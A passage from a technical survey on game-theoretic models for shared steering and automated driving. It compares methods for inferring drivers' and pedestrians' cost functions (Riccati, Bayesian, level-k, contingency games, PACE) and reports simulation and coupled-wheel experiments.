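If the automation only needs to predict the driver under the conditions it has already observed, any cost in the solution set is sufficient. Some differences between these costs remain harmless when conditions change. In the two-state model, w is the rate of change of y, so 2yw is the rate of change of y². If the car ends in the centre of the lane, the integral of the cross term is therefore −q₁₂y(0)². This depends only on where the car started, so the driver cannot influence it, however much the automation helps.

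The same argument fails in the six-state model if the speed changes. At 20 metres per second, ẏ = v + 20ψ, so a multiple of y(v + 20ψ) added to the driver's cost integrates to a constant and has no effect on steering. At 30 metres per second, ẏ = v + 30ψ, and the added term no longer integrates to a constant. Two costs that fit the driver's steering equally well at the lower speed therefore predict different steering at the higher speed.

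A change in the partner can matter just as much. Suppose that in the scalar game from the first section the driver has a gain of 1 and the automation a gain of 2. The driver may put a weight of 5 on the error and no weight on the automation's torque. Or the driver may put a weight of 1 on the error and a weight of 1 on the square of the automation's torque, because they dislike feeling it turn the wheel. While the automation's gain is 2, its squared torque is four times the squared error, so both drivers behave as if the weight on the error were 5. If the designer halves the automation's gain, the first driver's best response is a gain of 1.45 and the second's is 0.73.

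A designer can rule out some of these explanations by recording the driver at several speeds and levels of assistance and keeping only the cost functions that fit all the recordings. This works only if the driver's aims stay the same and the driver has had time to adapt to each setting.

### Twenty-six pairs at coupled steering wheels

Inga Charaja tested the methods on pairs of people, with a second person in place of the automation. Each of the fifty-two participants held a motorised steering wheel. The motors simulated a stiff spring and damper between the partners' wheels, so the two wheels turned almost together. A curtain separated the partners, who were not allowed to speak. Each saw a marker that moved sideways with the wheel and a reference line that scrolled down the screen, and was told to follow the line as well as possible.

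The analysis used the four seconds that followed about a minute of practice, during which the reference jumped between wheel angles of 120, 0 and −120 degrees. The model has two states, the wheel's angle and speed, and assigns each person a diagonal cost on deviation from the reference plus a cost on torque.

The study compared three methods. The Riccati method is the two-step calculation above. The likelihood method assumes that lower-cost movements are more probable and finds the costs that make the recorded movements most likely. The direct method starts with a guess at the costs, solves the game, compares the result with the recording, and repeats the process with a new guess.

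| Method | Median error, motion | Median error, torques | Mean time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccati | 127 | 167 | 0.04 s |
| Likelihood | 101 | 173 | 4.6 s |
| Direct | 90 | 144 | 292 s |

The errors are normalised sums of absolute deviations between the recorded movements and those of the fitted game. All the differences were statistically significant at the 0.01 level except the one between the first two methods' torque errors. The direct method has a built-in advantage on this measure because it minimises the deviation between the recorded and fitted movements, whereas the Riccati method minimises the violation of the equilibrium equations. But only the Riccati method is fast enough to update the estimate of a driver's cost function many times a second.

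All three methods fitted much worse than in simulations, and for several pairs none could reproduce even the motion of the wheel. In one pair, a participant spent part of the trial pushing away from the reference while the partner compensated. Some pairs' estimated gains were also far from any equilibrium of the assumed game. Inga Charaja suspects that the coupling between the wheels was not stiff enough for the model, and concludes that the system was too inaccurate to support reliable conclusions about human cooperation.

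The experiment also could not show whether the inferred costs predict anything new. The analysis used the same four seconds of steering to fit the costs and to measure the errors, and left out the 32 seconds that followed. A stricter test would fit the costs to a person's steering with one partner and use them to predict that person's steering with another.

Na and Cole (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, evaluate a model in which the driver's strategy comes from a Nash equilibrium with an automated steering controller. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, argues that identifying the driver without considering the automation often leads to poor designs, because drivers adapt to the assistance they get. Varga's system therefore identifies the driver and adjusts the automation while the two work together.

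### Noisy movements

People never repeat a movement exactly, and a method that assumes exact equilibrium behaviour may wrongly attribute this variation to their preferences. In *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025) estimate the noise together with the costs. Their game has a fixed end time and random disturbances to the state. Its equilibrium gains vary over time and are the same as in the game without noise.

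The method needs recordings of the same task repeated many times. At each instant, it estimates each player's gain by least squares from the states and actions across the repetitions. It then substitutes the gains into the Riccati differential equations, which again become linear in the unknown weights, and combines the equations from many instants. Finally, it subtracts the predicted motion from the observed motion and uses the size of the difference to estimate the strength of the noise.

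Günther and colleagues simulated a game with two states and 20 repetitions, and compared the true movements with those of the identified game. The table gives the largest errors relative to the largest true value, averaged over ten runs of the whole procedure.

| Instants used | Average motion | Average control | Variance of motion | Variance of control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% | 1.4 s |
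| 100 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.2 s |
| 500 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 16.8 s |

Two features of the method limit its use for steering. It gives a unique answer only if each player has at least as many independent inputs as there are states. In the simulations, each player had two inputs and there were two states, but a driver has one input, the steering torque, and a car has six states. The method also assumes that noise affects only the motion and that each player's action is an exact function of the state. A driver with unsteady hands adds noise to the action itself, and the proof that least squares recovers the exact gains does not cover that case. Günther and colleagues cite variability in human movement as a motivation but tested the method only in simulation.

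### Updating a belief about the driver

A driver-assistance system cannot wait for 20 repetitions. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) presents a method that updates a probability distribution over the driver's cost function with every new measurement.

Their method relies on two conditions that hold at every instant of an equilibrium. In the scalar game with a driver who minimises ∫(qx² + u²)dt and has the value function px², they are

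qx² + u² + 2pxẋ = 0 and u = −px.

The first condition is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, and the second gives the driver's best action. Both are linear in the unknowns p and q. If the error is 1, the driver pushes with −1, and the error changes at a rate of −3, then the second condition gives p = 1 and the first gives q = 5. Without noise, one measurement is enough to find both unknowns here.

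With noise, the two conditions hold only approximately. Bianchin and colleagues treat the mismatch as Gaussian and start from a Gaussian belief about the weights. The belief then stays Gaussian, and the system can update it with a few matrix operations, as in a Kalman filter, without storing old data.

Suppose the initial belief about p has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the noise in the second condition has a variance of 0.25. If the driver pushes with −1 when the error is 1, that condition alone moves the mean to 1.2 and cuts the variance to 0.2. The same noise at an error of 0.1 would leave the variance at 0.96, because steering gives very little information about the driver when the car is almost centred. The automation can therefore use the variance to judge how much it has learned. If several costs explain the data equally well, the estimate depends on the initial belief.

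The automation can draw many possible cost functions from its belief about the driver's objective, simulate the driver's behaviour for each and enclose the results in a forecast envelope. In a simulated LQ game with four states, Bianchin and colleagues predicted the next six seconds from the first 30 measurements, or 0.3 seconds of data. Using 10,000 draws, they calculated with 99 per cent confidence that a trajectory simulated from another draw would leave the envelope with a probability of at most 5.31 per cent.

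This guarantee concerns trajectories drawn from the belief, not the driver's actual trajectory. If the driver is not near an equilibrium, or the initial belief is badly wrong, the car may leave the envelope much more often. The simulations did not test either case, because the players followed an equilibrium and the initial belief came from the same distributions as their true costs. In a second simulation, a nonlinear game with one state, the estimates were accurate in states the system had visited and remained uncertain elsewhere. Bianchin and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

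### Learning without a torque sensor

The methods described so far use the driver's torque, which a car may not measure. *Learning Human Behavior in Shared Control* (2024) uses only the state. The car's dynamics and the automation's torque are known, so the automation can attribute the rest of the motion to the driver.

The method estimates the driver's gain with concurrent learning, which reuses informative past measurements alongside the latest one. Learning therefore continues on a straight stretch of road, provided that the stored measurements vary enough. The automation steers throughout and compensates for the driver's action. A second calculation finds a weighting matrix consistent with the estimated gain by solving a linear matrix inequality, which requires certain matrices built from the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. The evidence for the method comes from a simulation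 of a driver-assistance system.

Errors in the car model do more harm without a torque sensor. If the road is more slippery than the model assumes, the automation will attribute the missing tyre force to the driver and infer the wrong gain, and therefore the wrong cost function.

### Drivers who think only a few steps ahead

At equilibrium, the driver and the automation each respond optimally to the other. New users of an assistance system may not yet have worked out their optimal response. Soltanian and Zhang relax the equilibrium assumption in a shared-steering simulation where both players learn. Level-k models, from behavioural game theory, instead limit how many steps of reasoning a person takes. A level-0 driver steers as though the automation did not exist. The automation can respond optimally to that driver, a more sophisticated driver can respond optimally to that automation, and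 so on.

In the scalar game with weights of 5 for the driver and 8 for the automation, the level-0 driver has a gain of √5, or 2.24. The automation's best response is 1.37, and the next driver's best response to that is 1.25. Two more rounds bring the driver's gain to 1.06 and then 1.01, close to the equilibrium value of 1. The calculation resembles the learning process proposed for the via-point experiment, but the driver reaches each response by reasoning instead of practice. The gains at higher levels are so close that an observer would need precise measurements to distinguish them.

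A driver's limited foresight can also be mistaken for a different objective. Suppose the automation has a gain of 2 and a level-0 driver with a true weight of 5 has a gain of 2.24. An observer who assumes the driver responds optimally will infer a weight of about 13.9. The observer can tell the two explanations apart when the automation changes its gain. If the automation lowers its gain to 1, a driver with a weight of 13.9 who responds optimally will raise their own gain to 2.87, while the level-0 driver will stay at 2.24.

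In *Human Cognitive Learning in Shared Control*, by Wu, Jiang and Wang (2024), the machine estimates the driver's unknown cost from the motion and computes a policy for each level of reasoning. It then uses reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and error, to estimate how often the driver acts at each level, and it switches at random between forms of assistance matched to those levels. Wu and colleagues tested this method in a simulated driver-assistance system.

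*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, September 2026) addresses shared control in general. It assumes that the robot already knows the task's cost and has to learn only how the human reasons. Before the interaction, the robot computes policies for five levels of human reasoning. During the interaction, it simulates each level over every 0.06-second interval and measures how far the prediction is from the actual motion. If Eⱼ is the accumulated mismatch for level j, the robot gives that level a probability proportional to e^(−βEⱼ), where β sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best match.

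The robot then chooses the action that minimizes the expected cost over the next interval plus an estimate of all later costs. With a quadratic estimate and a simple approximation of the motion, its action depends only on the probability-weighted average of the five predicted human actions. Different beliefs that give the same average therefore lead to the same assistance.

In simulations of a nonlinear system with four states, the estimated probabilities approached the true ones within eight seconds for three kinds of simulated human. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match, fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues then compared their robot with two others that used the same estimates but applied policies computed in advance.

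| Robot's response | Robot's total cost | Robot's effort | Human's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action for the next interval | 112 | 26 | 68 |
| Stored policy for the likeliest level | 188 | 182 | 65 |
| Weighted average of stored policies | 155 | 122 | 62 |

The new response gave the robot the lowest cost, mainly because the robot did much less. The human worked 4 to 8 per cent harder than with the alternatives. Whether that counts as better assistance depends on the system's purpose. The comparison used only one starting state. Over 50 starting states, the new response's cost averaged 92 with a standard deviation of 53, but the other two responses were not tested this way.

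These simulated humans switched at random among the same five policies that the robot used as candidates, so one candidate was always exactly right. A real driver may follow none of the five, but the robot would still divide all the probability among them, and would represent a distracted or tired driver as a mixture of levels of reasoning.

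## Robots and cars that solve repeated linear-quadratic approximations

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had a small wheeled robot cross a room while two people walked through it. The robot had to reach its goal and stay more than a metre away from both people, and it assumed they had their own goals and wanted to keep the same distance. This situation is further from linear-quadratic than a handle on a track or a car in its lane, because turning changes the direction of motion and the penalty for closeness applies only within a certain distance. The robot therefore solved a series of LQ games, each approximating the real game around its latest plan. It planned ten seconds ahead, replanned every quarter of a second and needed less than 50 milliseconds for each new plan.

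At one point, one person turned sharply right, which the robot had not predicted. The robot kept to the right of its earlier path, then turned left to stay clear of both people. The calculation is therefore fast enough to use around people. But the robot never learned what the two people wanted. It assumed a cost for each of them and replanned often to correct its mistakes.

### The algorithm

The robot models each person as a point that moves at constant speed v in the direction ψ and can choose only how fast to turn:

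ṗ₁ = v cos ψ, ṗ₂ = v sin ψ, ψ̇ = u,

where p₁ and p₂ are the person's coordinates. The algorithm starts with a guess at every player's policy, for example that nobody turns or accelerates, and repeats the following steps.

1. Simulate the game with the current policies. This gives a path x̂(t) and each player's actions ûᵢ(t) along it.
2. Linearise the dynamics. For a small departure δx from the path, the motion roughly obeys δẋ = A(t)δx + ΣBᵢ(t)δuᵢ, where the matrices contain the derivatives of the true dynamics along the path.
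3. Replace each player's cost with a quadratic function that has the same value, slope and curvature along the path.
4. Solve the resulting LQ game by working backwards through the coupled Riccati equations. Each player's new policy is uᵢ = ûᵢ − Kᵢ(t)δx − αᵢ(t). The gain Kᵢ corrects departures from the path, and αᵢ moves the path itself.
5. Update the policies, but use only a fraction η of αᵢ.

The algorithm stops when the path no longer changes, at which point every αᵢ is zero.

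The fraction η matters because the linear model is accurate only near the path. For someone walking at 1 metre per second, the model predicts that a turn of 0.1 radians will produce a sideways speed of 0.1 metres per second, which is almost exactly right. For a turn of 1 radian, it predicts a sideways speed of 1 metre per second and an unchanged forward speed, but the true values are 0.84 and 0.54. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that full steps often made the algorithm diverge, while a small fixed fraction such as 0.01 usually worked. In the single-player version, the designer can check that each step lowers the cost, but this test isn't available in a game because a step can lower one player's cost and raise another's.

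They also simulated two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, a game with 14 state variables. Each round of the algorithm took less than 8 milliseconds, and it found a solution from scratch in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop.

### What convergence does not guarantee

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges from every starting guess, so they tested it from 500 random guesses in a simulation of three people swapping places in a hallway too narrow for all of them to pass at once. Six runs failed to converge and were replaced. Nearly all the others ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. Five ended in other solutions, in which people who were supposed to stay a metre apart came within half a metre of each other.

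When the algorithm converges, its policies form a Nash equilibrium of the last LQ approximation, but they may not form even a local equilibrium of the original game. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy slightly. The approximation leaves out some higher-order effects of one player's actions on another's costs. These effects don't arise with a single player, so the single-player version converges to a local optimum.

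Even if the robot finds a true local equilibrium, the person may be acting on a different one. Suppose the robot meets one person in the hallway. In one equilibrium the robot steps aside, and in another the person does. The robot's starting guess determines which one it finds, and because it starts each new calculation from its last solution, it tends to keep finding the same one. If each expects the other to step aside, neither gives way.

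One remedy is for the robot to infer which equilibrium people are playing and then play its own part in it. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) describes this approach in its review of earlier work. *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (2024) instead guides a game-based planner with predictions from models trained on data.

### A driver who may pull out

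With unknown objectives, the robot also has to act before it knows which game it is in. Suppose an automated car in the left lane is catching up with a slower car in the right lane, whose driver may pull out to pass a truck. The automated car estimates a 40 per cent chance of this. If the driver pulls out, the automated car must be 6 metres per second slower in three seconds. If the driver stays, it should be back at its original speed by then. It can slow by at most 2.5 metres per second each second, and its cost is the sum of the squares of its three speed changes, one for each second. The driver's intention becomes obvious after the first second.

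| What the automated car assumes at first | Speed lost in the first second | Cost if the driver pulls out | Cost if the driver stays | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver will stay, as is more likely | 0 | cannot slow down in time | 0 | – |
| It will never find out | 2.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| It will find out in one second | 1.0 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| It already knows the intention | 2.0 or 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 4.8 |

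This calculation leaves out how the driver reacts to the automated car. The following methods include that reaction and use full models of the cars' motion. Most use solvers other than Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' algorithm, and many compute open-loop equilibria, which they recompute as the situation changes.

### Acting on the current best estimate

The simplest approach is to estimate the driver's objective and act as though the estimate were correct. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) estimates three cost parameters for every other driver: their desired speed, their desired lane position, and how much they dislike being close to other cars. The last parameter measures how aggressive a driver is.

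The automated car keeps a Gaussian belief about these parameters and updates it with an unscented Kalman filter. The filter picks candidate values spread around the current mean. For each candidate, the car solves the game and predicts where everyone will be one step later. It compares the predictions with what happened and shifts the belief towards the candidates whose predictions were closest. With q unknown parameters there are 2q + 1 candidates, so two other drivers require 13 candidates at every step. A 16-core processor solves the 13 games in parallel.

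In simulations of overtaking, ramp merging and obstacle avoidance, the median error in the estimated desired speed fell by a factor of 100 within 12 seconds, and the error in the desired lane by a factor of 20. The error in aggressiveness only halved, because drivers who are far apart give no evidence of how much they mind being close. This is another failure of persistent excitation. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that it matters little because the parameter doesn't affect anyone's movements until the cars are close, but a car deciding whether to enter a narrow gap needs the estimate before then.

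The automated car's predictions for the next three seconds were initially about 4 metres off. After about one second, they were nearly as accurate as predictions made with the true objectives. Compared with straight-line predictions, they were much better for ramp merging but only slightly better for overtaking.

The method assumes that the other drivers know everyone's objectives, including the automated car's (the informed-peer assumption). Le Cleac'h and colleagues adopt this assumption so that the car does not have to "estimate the estimates" of the other drivers, as it would in Soltanian and Zhang's approach. Le Cleac'h and colleagues report that the method performed well even when the simulated drivers had only noisy estimates of each other's objectives.

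A Gaussian belief has a single peak, so it represents a desired speed better than a choice between two lanes. If the driver wants either the left lane or the right one, the mean may lie on the line between them, where neither kind of driver wants to be. A more cautious version of LUCIDGames reduces this danger by drawing ellipses around the paths predicted by all the candidates and keeping the automated car out of them. The car slows down while the driver's intention is unclear and speeds up again as the ellipses shrink.

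### Estimating an objective from incomplete measurements

LUCIDGames assumes that the automated car can measure the full state, but a camera may show another car's position and heading but not its speed. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, estimate the missing quantities together with the objectives. An earlier version, in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021), worked only on interactions that had already ended.

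Let yₜ be the measurement at time t and h(xₜ) the measurement that the true state would produce without noise. The method solves

min over θ, x, u, λ of Σₜ ‖yₜ − h(xₜ)‖² subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0.

Here θ contains all the players' cost parameters. The constraint G = 0 combines the equations of motion with every player's first-order conditions for an open-loop Nash equilibrium, and λ contains the multipliers in those conditions. The method therefore looks for costs whose equilibrium would have produced the measurements. Because the unknown weights multiply the unknown states, the problem is nonconvex even for an LQ game, and the result can depend on the starting guess.

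Peters and colleagues compared this with a method that first reconstructs the motion, then finds the costs that come closest to satisfying the equilibrium conditions, much as Inga Charaja's Riccati method does for steering. They used 880 noisy recordings of two simulated cars avoiding a collision. The older method returned costs that led to an unsolvable game in 104 cases with full-state observations and in 218 cases without speed observations. The new method had no such failures.

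The new method also predicted interactions in progress better, giving more accurate predictions after 5 of the game's 25 time steps than the older method did after 15. In one example, a car turned left early to avoid another car it would meet later. Because the new method includes future steps in the game, it could explain the turn by a modest preference for keeping its distance. The older method treated the last observation as the end of the game, so it could explain the turn only by an extreme preference for distance, and it predicted that the cars would drive away from each other.

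Like LUCIDGames, the method makes the informed-peer assumption. The simulated cars satisfied it, so the experiments tested the method with noise and missing speeds, but not with drivers who don't know each other's aims.

### Planning for several intentions

A planner can also keep several possible intentions in mind. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, create a copy of the driver for each possible intention. Each copy has to avoid colliding with the automated car. The automated car has no such constraint but minimises

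L₁ + Σₖ [pₖ/(1 − pₖ)] Lₖ,

where L₁ is its own cost, Lₖ is the cost of copy k and pₖ is that copy's probability. If the driver will probably pull out, with p = 0.9, the driver's cost counts nine times as much as the automated car's own cost. The automated car then keeps out of the way so that the driver doesn't have to swerve. At p = 0.4 the weight is 0.67 and the two share the work of avoiding each other. As p approaches zero, the automated car leaves the work to the driver.

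The method uses feedback policies, so the automated car's plan accounts for how each copy will react. The car's behavior can range smoothly from cautious to assertive, but the plan relies most on the human driver to avoid a collision in the cases assigned a low probability. A driver who pulls out without looking does not know that the plan treated this as unlikely and relies on them to avoid the collision.

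This method also ignores that the automated car will soon know more. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) adds a branching time, the moment when the driver's intention should become clear. The automated car plans one path for each intention and minimises the probability-weighted average of their costs, but its actions must be the same on every path until the branching time. The table's third row shows such a plan. The car brakes a little at first, which leaves enough time to slow down if the driver pulls out and wastes little effort if the driver stays. If the branching time is immediate, the method plans separately for each intention, and the car has to guess which one is right. If the branching time is at the end of the plan, the car prepares for every intention throughout.

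To estimate the branching time, the automated car predicts a path for each possible intention of the driver and calculates how its belief would change if the driver followed that path. It chooses the first time at which it would be about 96 per cent sure of the driver's intention, whichever path the driver followed.

Peters and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a pedestrian crossing a road and of a car overtaking another that might change lanes, with 70 starting positions for each. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed in less than 1 per cent of runs. The contingency planner also had a lower cost than one that assumed it would never learn the other agent's intention. This advantage depended on a good estimate of the branching time, shrinking when the planner always assumed certainty after one step and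 growing when it received the true time.

The method assumes that the driver knows their own intention and responds optimally to the path the automated car has planned for that intention. In effect, the driver knows the automated car's cost function and can foresee what it will do once it recognises the intention. Peters and colleagues simulated people's behaviour using solutions of the same kind of game, so they did not test this assumption.

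### Acting in order to learn

A contingency planner waits until the intention is certain, but the automated car could also try to reveal it sooner. In the table, knowing the intention from the start would lower the expected cost from 6.3 to 4.8, so a probing move that revealed it at once would be worthwhile if it added less than 1.5 to the expected cost.

Hu and Fisac describe an earlier approach, by Sadigh and colleagues, that adds a reward for information to the robot's cost function. The designer must choose the size of this reward. If it is too large, the robot gives up some task performance for information it cannot use, and if it is too small, the robot may not probe when it should.

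Hu and Fisac avoid the choice by making the robot's belief b part of the state. The lowest expected cost from state x and belief b then satisfies

V(x, b) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[V(x′, b′)] },

where ℓ is the cost of the current step, and x′ and b′ are the next state and belief. The robot's action influences what it will observe and therefore b′, so the equation already includes the benefit of learning. The robot probes only as far as this lowers its expected cost, a property that engineers call dual control. Solving the equation exactly is impossible in all but the simplest cases. Hu and Fisac approximate it with a tree of sampled futures, in which the robot learns during the first few steps and then uses what it has learned.

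In Hu and Fisac's driving example, the human driver has a preferred lane and is partly attentive and partly distracted. An attentive driver makes room for a merging car and a distracted one does not, so starting to merge can reveal how attentive the driver is. The driver chooses actions at random, with better actions exponentially more likely, and Hu and Fisac calculate how good each action is with Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' algorithm. In a second version, the driver may ignore the robot, or may expect it to play its part of a Nash equilibrium, to do what is worst for the driver, or to do what is best for the driver. The tests were simulations, and none of the simulated drivers were modeled as suspecting that the robot might be testing them.

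Research in 2026 has returned to an explicit reward for information. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, derive a general formula for the reward that works with many kinds of model and estimator. For one unknown number, a common special case is simple. In the scalar game from the first section, suppose player 1 does not know player 2's gain. If its belief about the gain has variance Σ and random disturbances have variance σ², observing the motion over a short time Δt from a distance x provides

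½ log(1 + x²Δt²Σ/σ²)

of information. A player who wants to learn will therefore keep the object away from the target, against its usual aim. The special case holds the belief fixed during planning. It therefore credits a second measurement with as much information as the first, even if it would teach the player much less.

Palafox and colleagues tested the reward in simulated chases, in which an evader had to learn a pursuer's cost. In one, where the pursuer used a linear policy with unknown cost matrices, a larger weight on information made the evader's estimates more accurate and improved its predictions of pursuer movements it had not seen. Against a pursuer with nonlinear dynamics, an evader that only tried to escape still learned more than one that moved at random, perhaps because fleeing already made the pursuer move in informative ways. The linear pursuer heads for the evader's current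 position, so it does not need to know the evader's objective and cannot exploit the evader's attempts to learn.

In *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (2024), the uncertain player decides how much information to gather before a one-off game begins. In *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (2024), Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the informed player deliberately signals its objective.

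### More than two players

Each extra player slows the calculation. In Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' algorithm, the time to solve the coupled Riccati equations grows as N³n³, where N is the number of players and n the number of state variables. If each player adds four state variables, the time grows as N⁶, so doubling the number of players multiplies it by 64. LUCIDGames took an average of 7.6 milliseconds per update with two cars, 26 with three and 87 with four, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

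The number of possible situations grows even faster. Four drivers with two possible intentions each give 16 combinations, and ten drivers give 1,024. Laine and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that the other drivers do not react to each other. Ten drivers then need only 20 copies, but the automated car cannot predict that one driver will brake because another pulls out.

Drivers also reveal their intentions at different times. If one driver's intention will be clear in one second and another's in three, a planner with a single branching time must either commit too early or stay cautious for too long. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, give the plan several branching times. With two drivers and two possible intentions each, the four possible paths share the same actions until the first driver's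 intention is clear, then split into two pairs, and then into four once the second driver's is clear. The solver works on the four games in parallel, averages the parts of the plans that have to agree, penalises departures from this average, and repeats.

They simulated a robot passing two people who crossed its path one after the other. In 100 pairs of runs, the robot succeeded 94 times with the new method, which uses several branching times, and 66 times with the old one, which uses one. Only the new method succeeded in 32 pairs, and only the old one in 4. In the 62 pairs where both succeeded, the new method lowered the robot's cost by 15 per cent. Some of the new method's failures were overcautious stops, and others were safety violations caused by the solver not converging. As with the algorithm from 2019, the solution is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

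The average solution time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, which is still too slow for the simulated robot, because it took a new action every 0.2 seconds. In a highway example with four other vehicles and 16 combinations of intentions, the median time was 2.14 seconds. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) instead splits the work between a contingency game that chooses the movements and a separate layer above it that makes strategic decisions.

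### Simulated drivers and real ones

Lechardoy and colleagues and Palafox and colleagues both tested their 2026 methods only in simulation, where the other agents behaved as the robot's model assumed, apart from the unknown parameters and some noise. Le Cleac'h and colleagues chose simulated drivers because the real drivers in recorded traffic cannot react to the automated car. Researchers can still use recordings to test predictions. In a comparison on highway data that Le Cleac'h and colleagues cite, the most accurate of several methods assumed that every car would keep its current velocity.

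That result sets a demanding standard for ordinary highway driving, where drivers may hardly need to respond to each other. Game-based planners should be most useful when drivers do need to respond, as in merging, but testing this requires people who can react. The two people who walked around Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' robot could react to it, but the demonstration did not measure whether they followed the predicted equilibrium or compare the robot with one using a simpler planner.

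## Two players who learn about each other at the same time

Many of the methods above make the informed-peer assumption, including Li and colleagues' sharing rule, the inverse methods for steering and LUCIDGames. The assumption is reasonable if the partner has had time to get used to the robot. But a partner who is still learning responds to a wrong idea of what the robot will do, much as the level-0 driver did, so the robot's estimate of the partner's objective is biased.

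In the scalar game, let player 1 be a robot with a gain of 1 and player 2 a person who puts a weight of q₂ = 8 on the error. A person who expects no help uses the gain they would use alone, √8 or about 2.83. The robot measures this gain correctly and puts it into the person's Riccati equation together with its own gain:

q̂₂ = 2.83² + 2 × 2.83 × 1 ≈ 13.7.

The estimate of 13.7 is about 70 per cent too high, and more data will not improve it as long as the person expects no help. If the robot solves the game again with this weight for the person, it lowers its own gain to 0.74 and so helps less than before. The correct calculation uses the gain that the person expected from the robot, which was 0, and gives a weight of 2.83² + 2 × 2.83 × 0 = 8.

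### When both players are learning

When both players make this assumption, each player's errors can make the other's worse. Suppose the true weights are 5 and 8, and both players initially estimate that each weight is 3. Each expects the other to use a gain of 1, since 1² + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3. Player 1's best response is a gain of 1.45, and player 2's is 2. Each player then infers the other's weight from the gain it observes.

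| Player observed | True weight | Estimate if the observer assumes an informed peer | Estimate if the observer uses what the player expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Player 2 | 8 | 9.8 | 8 |

If the players keep the informed-peer assumption and solve the game again after each observation, player 1's successive estimates of q₂ are 9.8, 5.6, 10.1 and 6.2. In this game the swings slowly die out. If the players had equal weights, the swings would hardly shrink, and if the object also had a slight tendency to drift away from the target, they would grow.

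Liu, Zhang and Tomizuka (2016), in *Who to Blame?*, analysed this problem for robots that each minimise a cost over the next time step only. They found that conventional learning strategies can make a group of robots unstable because each robot ignores the imperfections of the others. They compared two strategies, which Kambam (2018) describes in *Multi-Agent Coordination and Control under Information Asymmetry*. Under "Blame Me", a robot treats the other's action as optimal and attributes every prediction error to its own estimate. Under "Blame All", it allows that the other robot may also have acted on a wrong estimate. This requires it to track the other's beliefs, so it also estimates its own cost parameter, even though it knows the true value.

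A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the next position be x + u₁ + u₂, and let robot i minimise the square of the next position plus θᵢuᵢ², where θᵢ is its weight on effort. If robot 2 expects robot 1 to apply û₁, its best action u₂ satisfies

θ₂ = −(x + û₁ + u₂)/u₂.

Under Blame Me, robot 1 puts its actual action u₁ into this formula in place of û₁. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and each robot starts with an estimate of 0.55 for the other's weight. The next four estimates are 0.41, 0.72, 0.19 and 2.1, so an initial error of 10 per cent grows until the estimate is about four times the true value. Under Blame All, robot 1 uses the action that robot 2 expected and finds the true value of 0.5 after one step.

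For the general version, Kambam reports that the estimates reach their true values within two time steps. Kambam also ran the algorithm on two mobile robots that moved as if they were carrying a load between them, and found that they recovered poorly from disturbances because they planned only one step ahead. In Kambam's own algorithm, each robot solves an infinite-horizon LQ control problem for the whole team and applies its part of the solution. The robots resisted disturbances better with this method. But once their estimates are correct, they all minimise the same cost function, so this is a coordination problem rather than a game between players with different aims.

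### PACE step by step

Zhang later worked with Soltanian to extend the idea to continuous-time LQ games with an infinite horizon. They call their method Peer-Aware Cost Estimation (PACE). Player 1 keeps an estimate Q̂₂ of player 2's cost matrix and an estimate Q̂₁ of what player 2 currently believes player 1's cost matrix to be. Player 2 does the same. At every sampling time, player 1 goes through five steps.

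1. **Store the history.** Player 1 records the state, its own force, and the Riccati matrices P̂₁ and P̂₂ that follow from the two estimates. It keeps the latest N records.
2. **Predict the trajectory.** For each stored time, player 1 works out the force that player 2 would have applied if Q̂₂ were correct. It then simulates the motion from the oldest stored state and compares the result with the states it observed.
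3. **Simulate the other player's learning.** Player 2 is making the same comparison. Its prediction errors arise because it expects player 1 to apply a force û₁ when player 1 actually applies u₁. Player 1 knows u₁ and can calculate û₁ from Q̂₁, so it can calculate player 2's prediction error e from ė = Ae + B₁(u₁ − û₁).
4. **Update both estimates.** Each prediction error gives a loss, the average of its square over the stored times. Player 1 changes every entry of Q̂₁ and Q̂₂ in the direction that reduces the corresponding loss, by an amount proportional to a learning rate α.
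5. **Solve the Riccati equations again.** Player 1 solves the coupled equations for the new pair of estimates, which gives player 2's expected gain. It then solves its own Riccati equation with that gain and its true cost matrix Q₁, and uses the resulting gain until the next sampling time.

The correction for bias is in the second step. To find player 2's force at a stored time, player 1 solves

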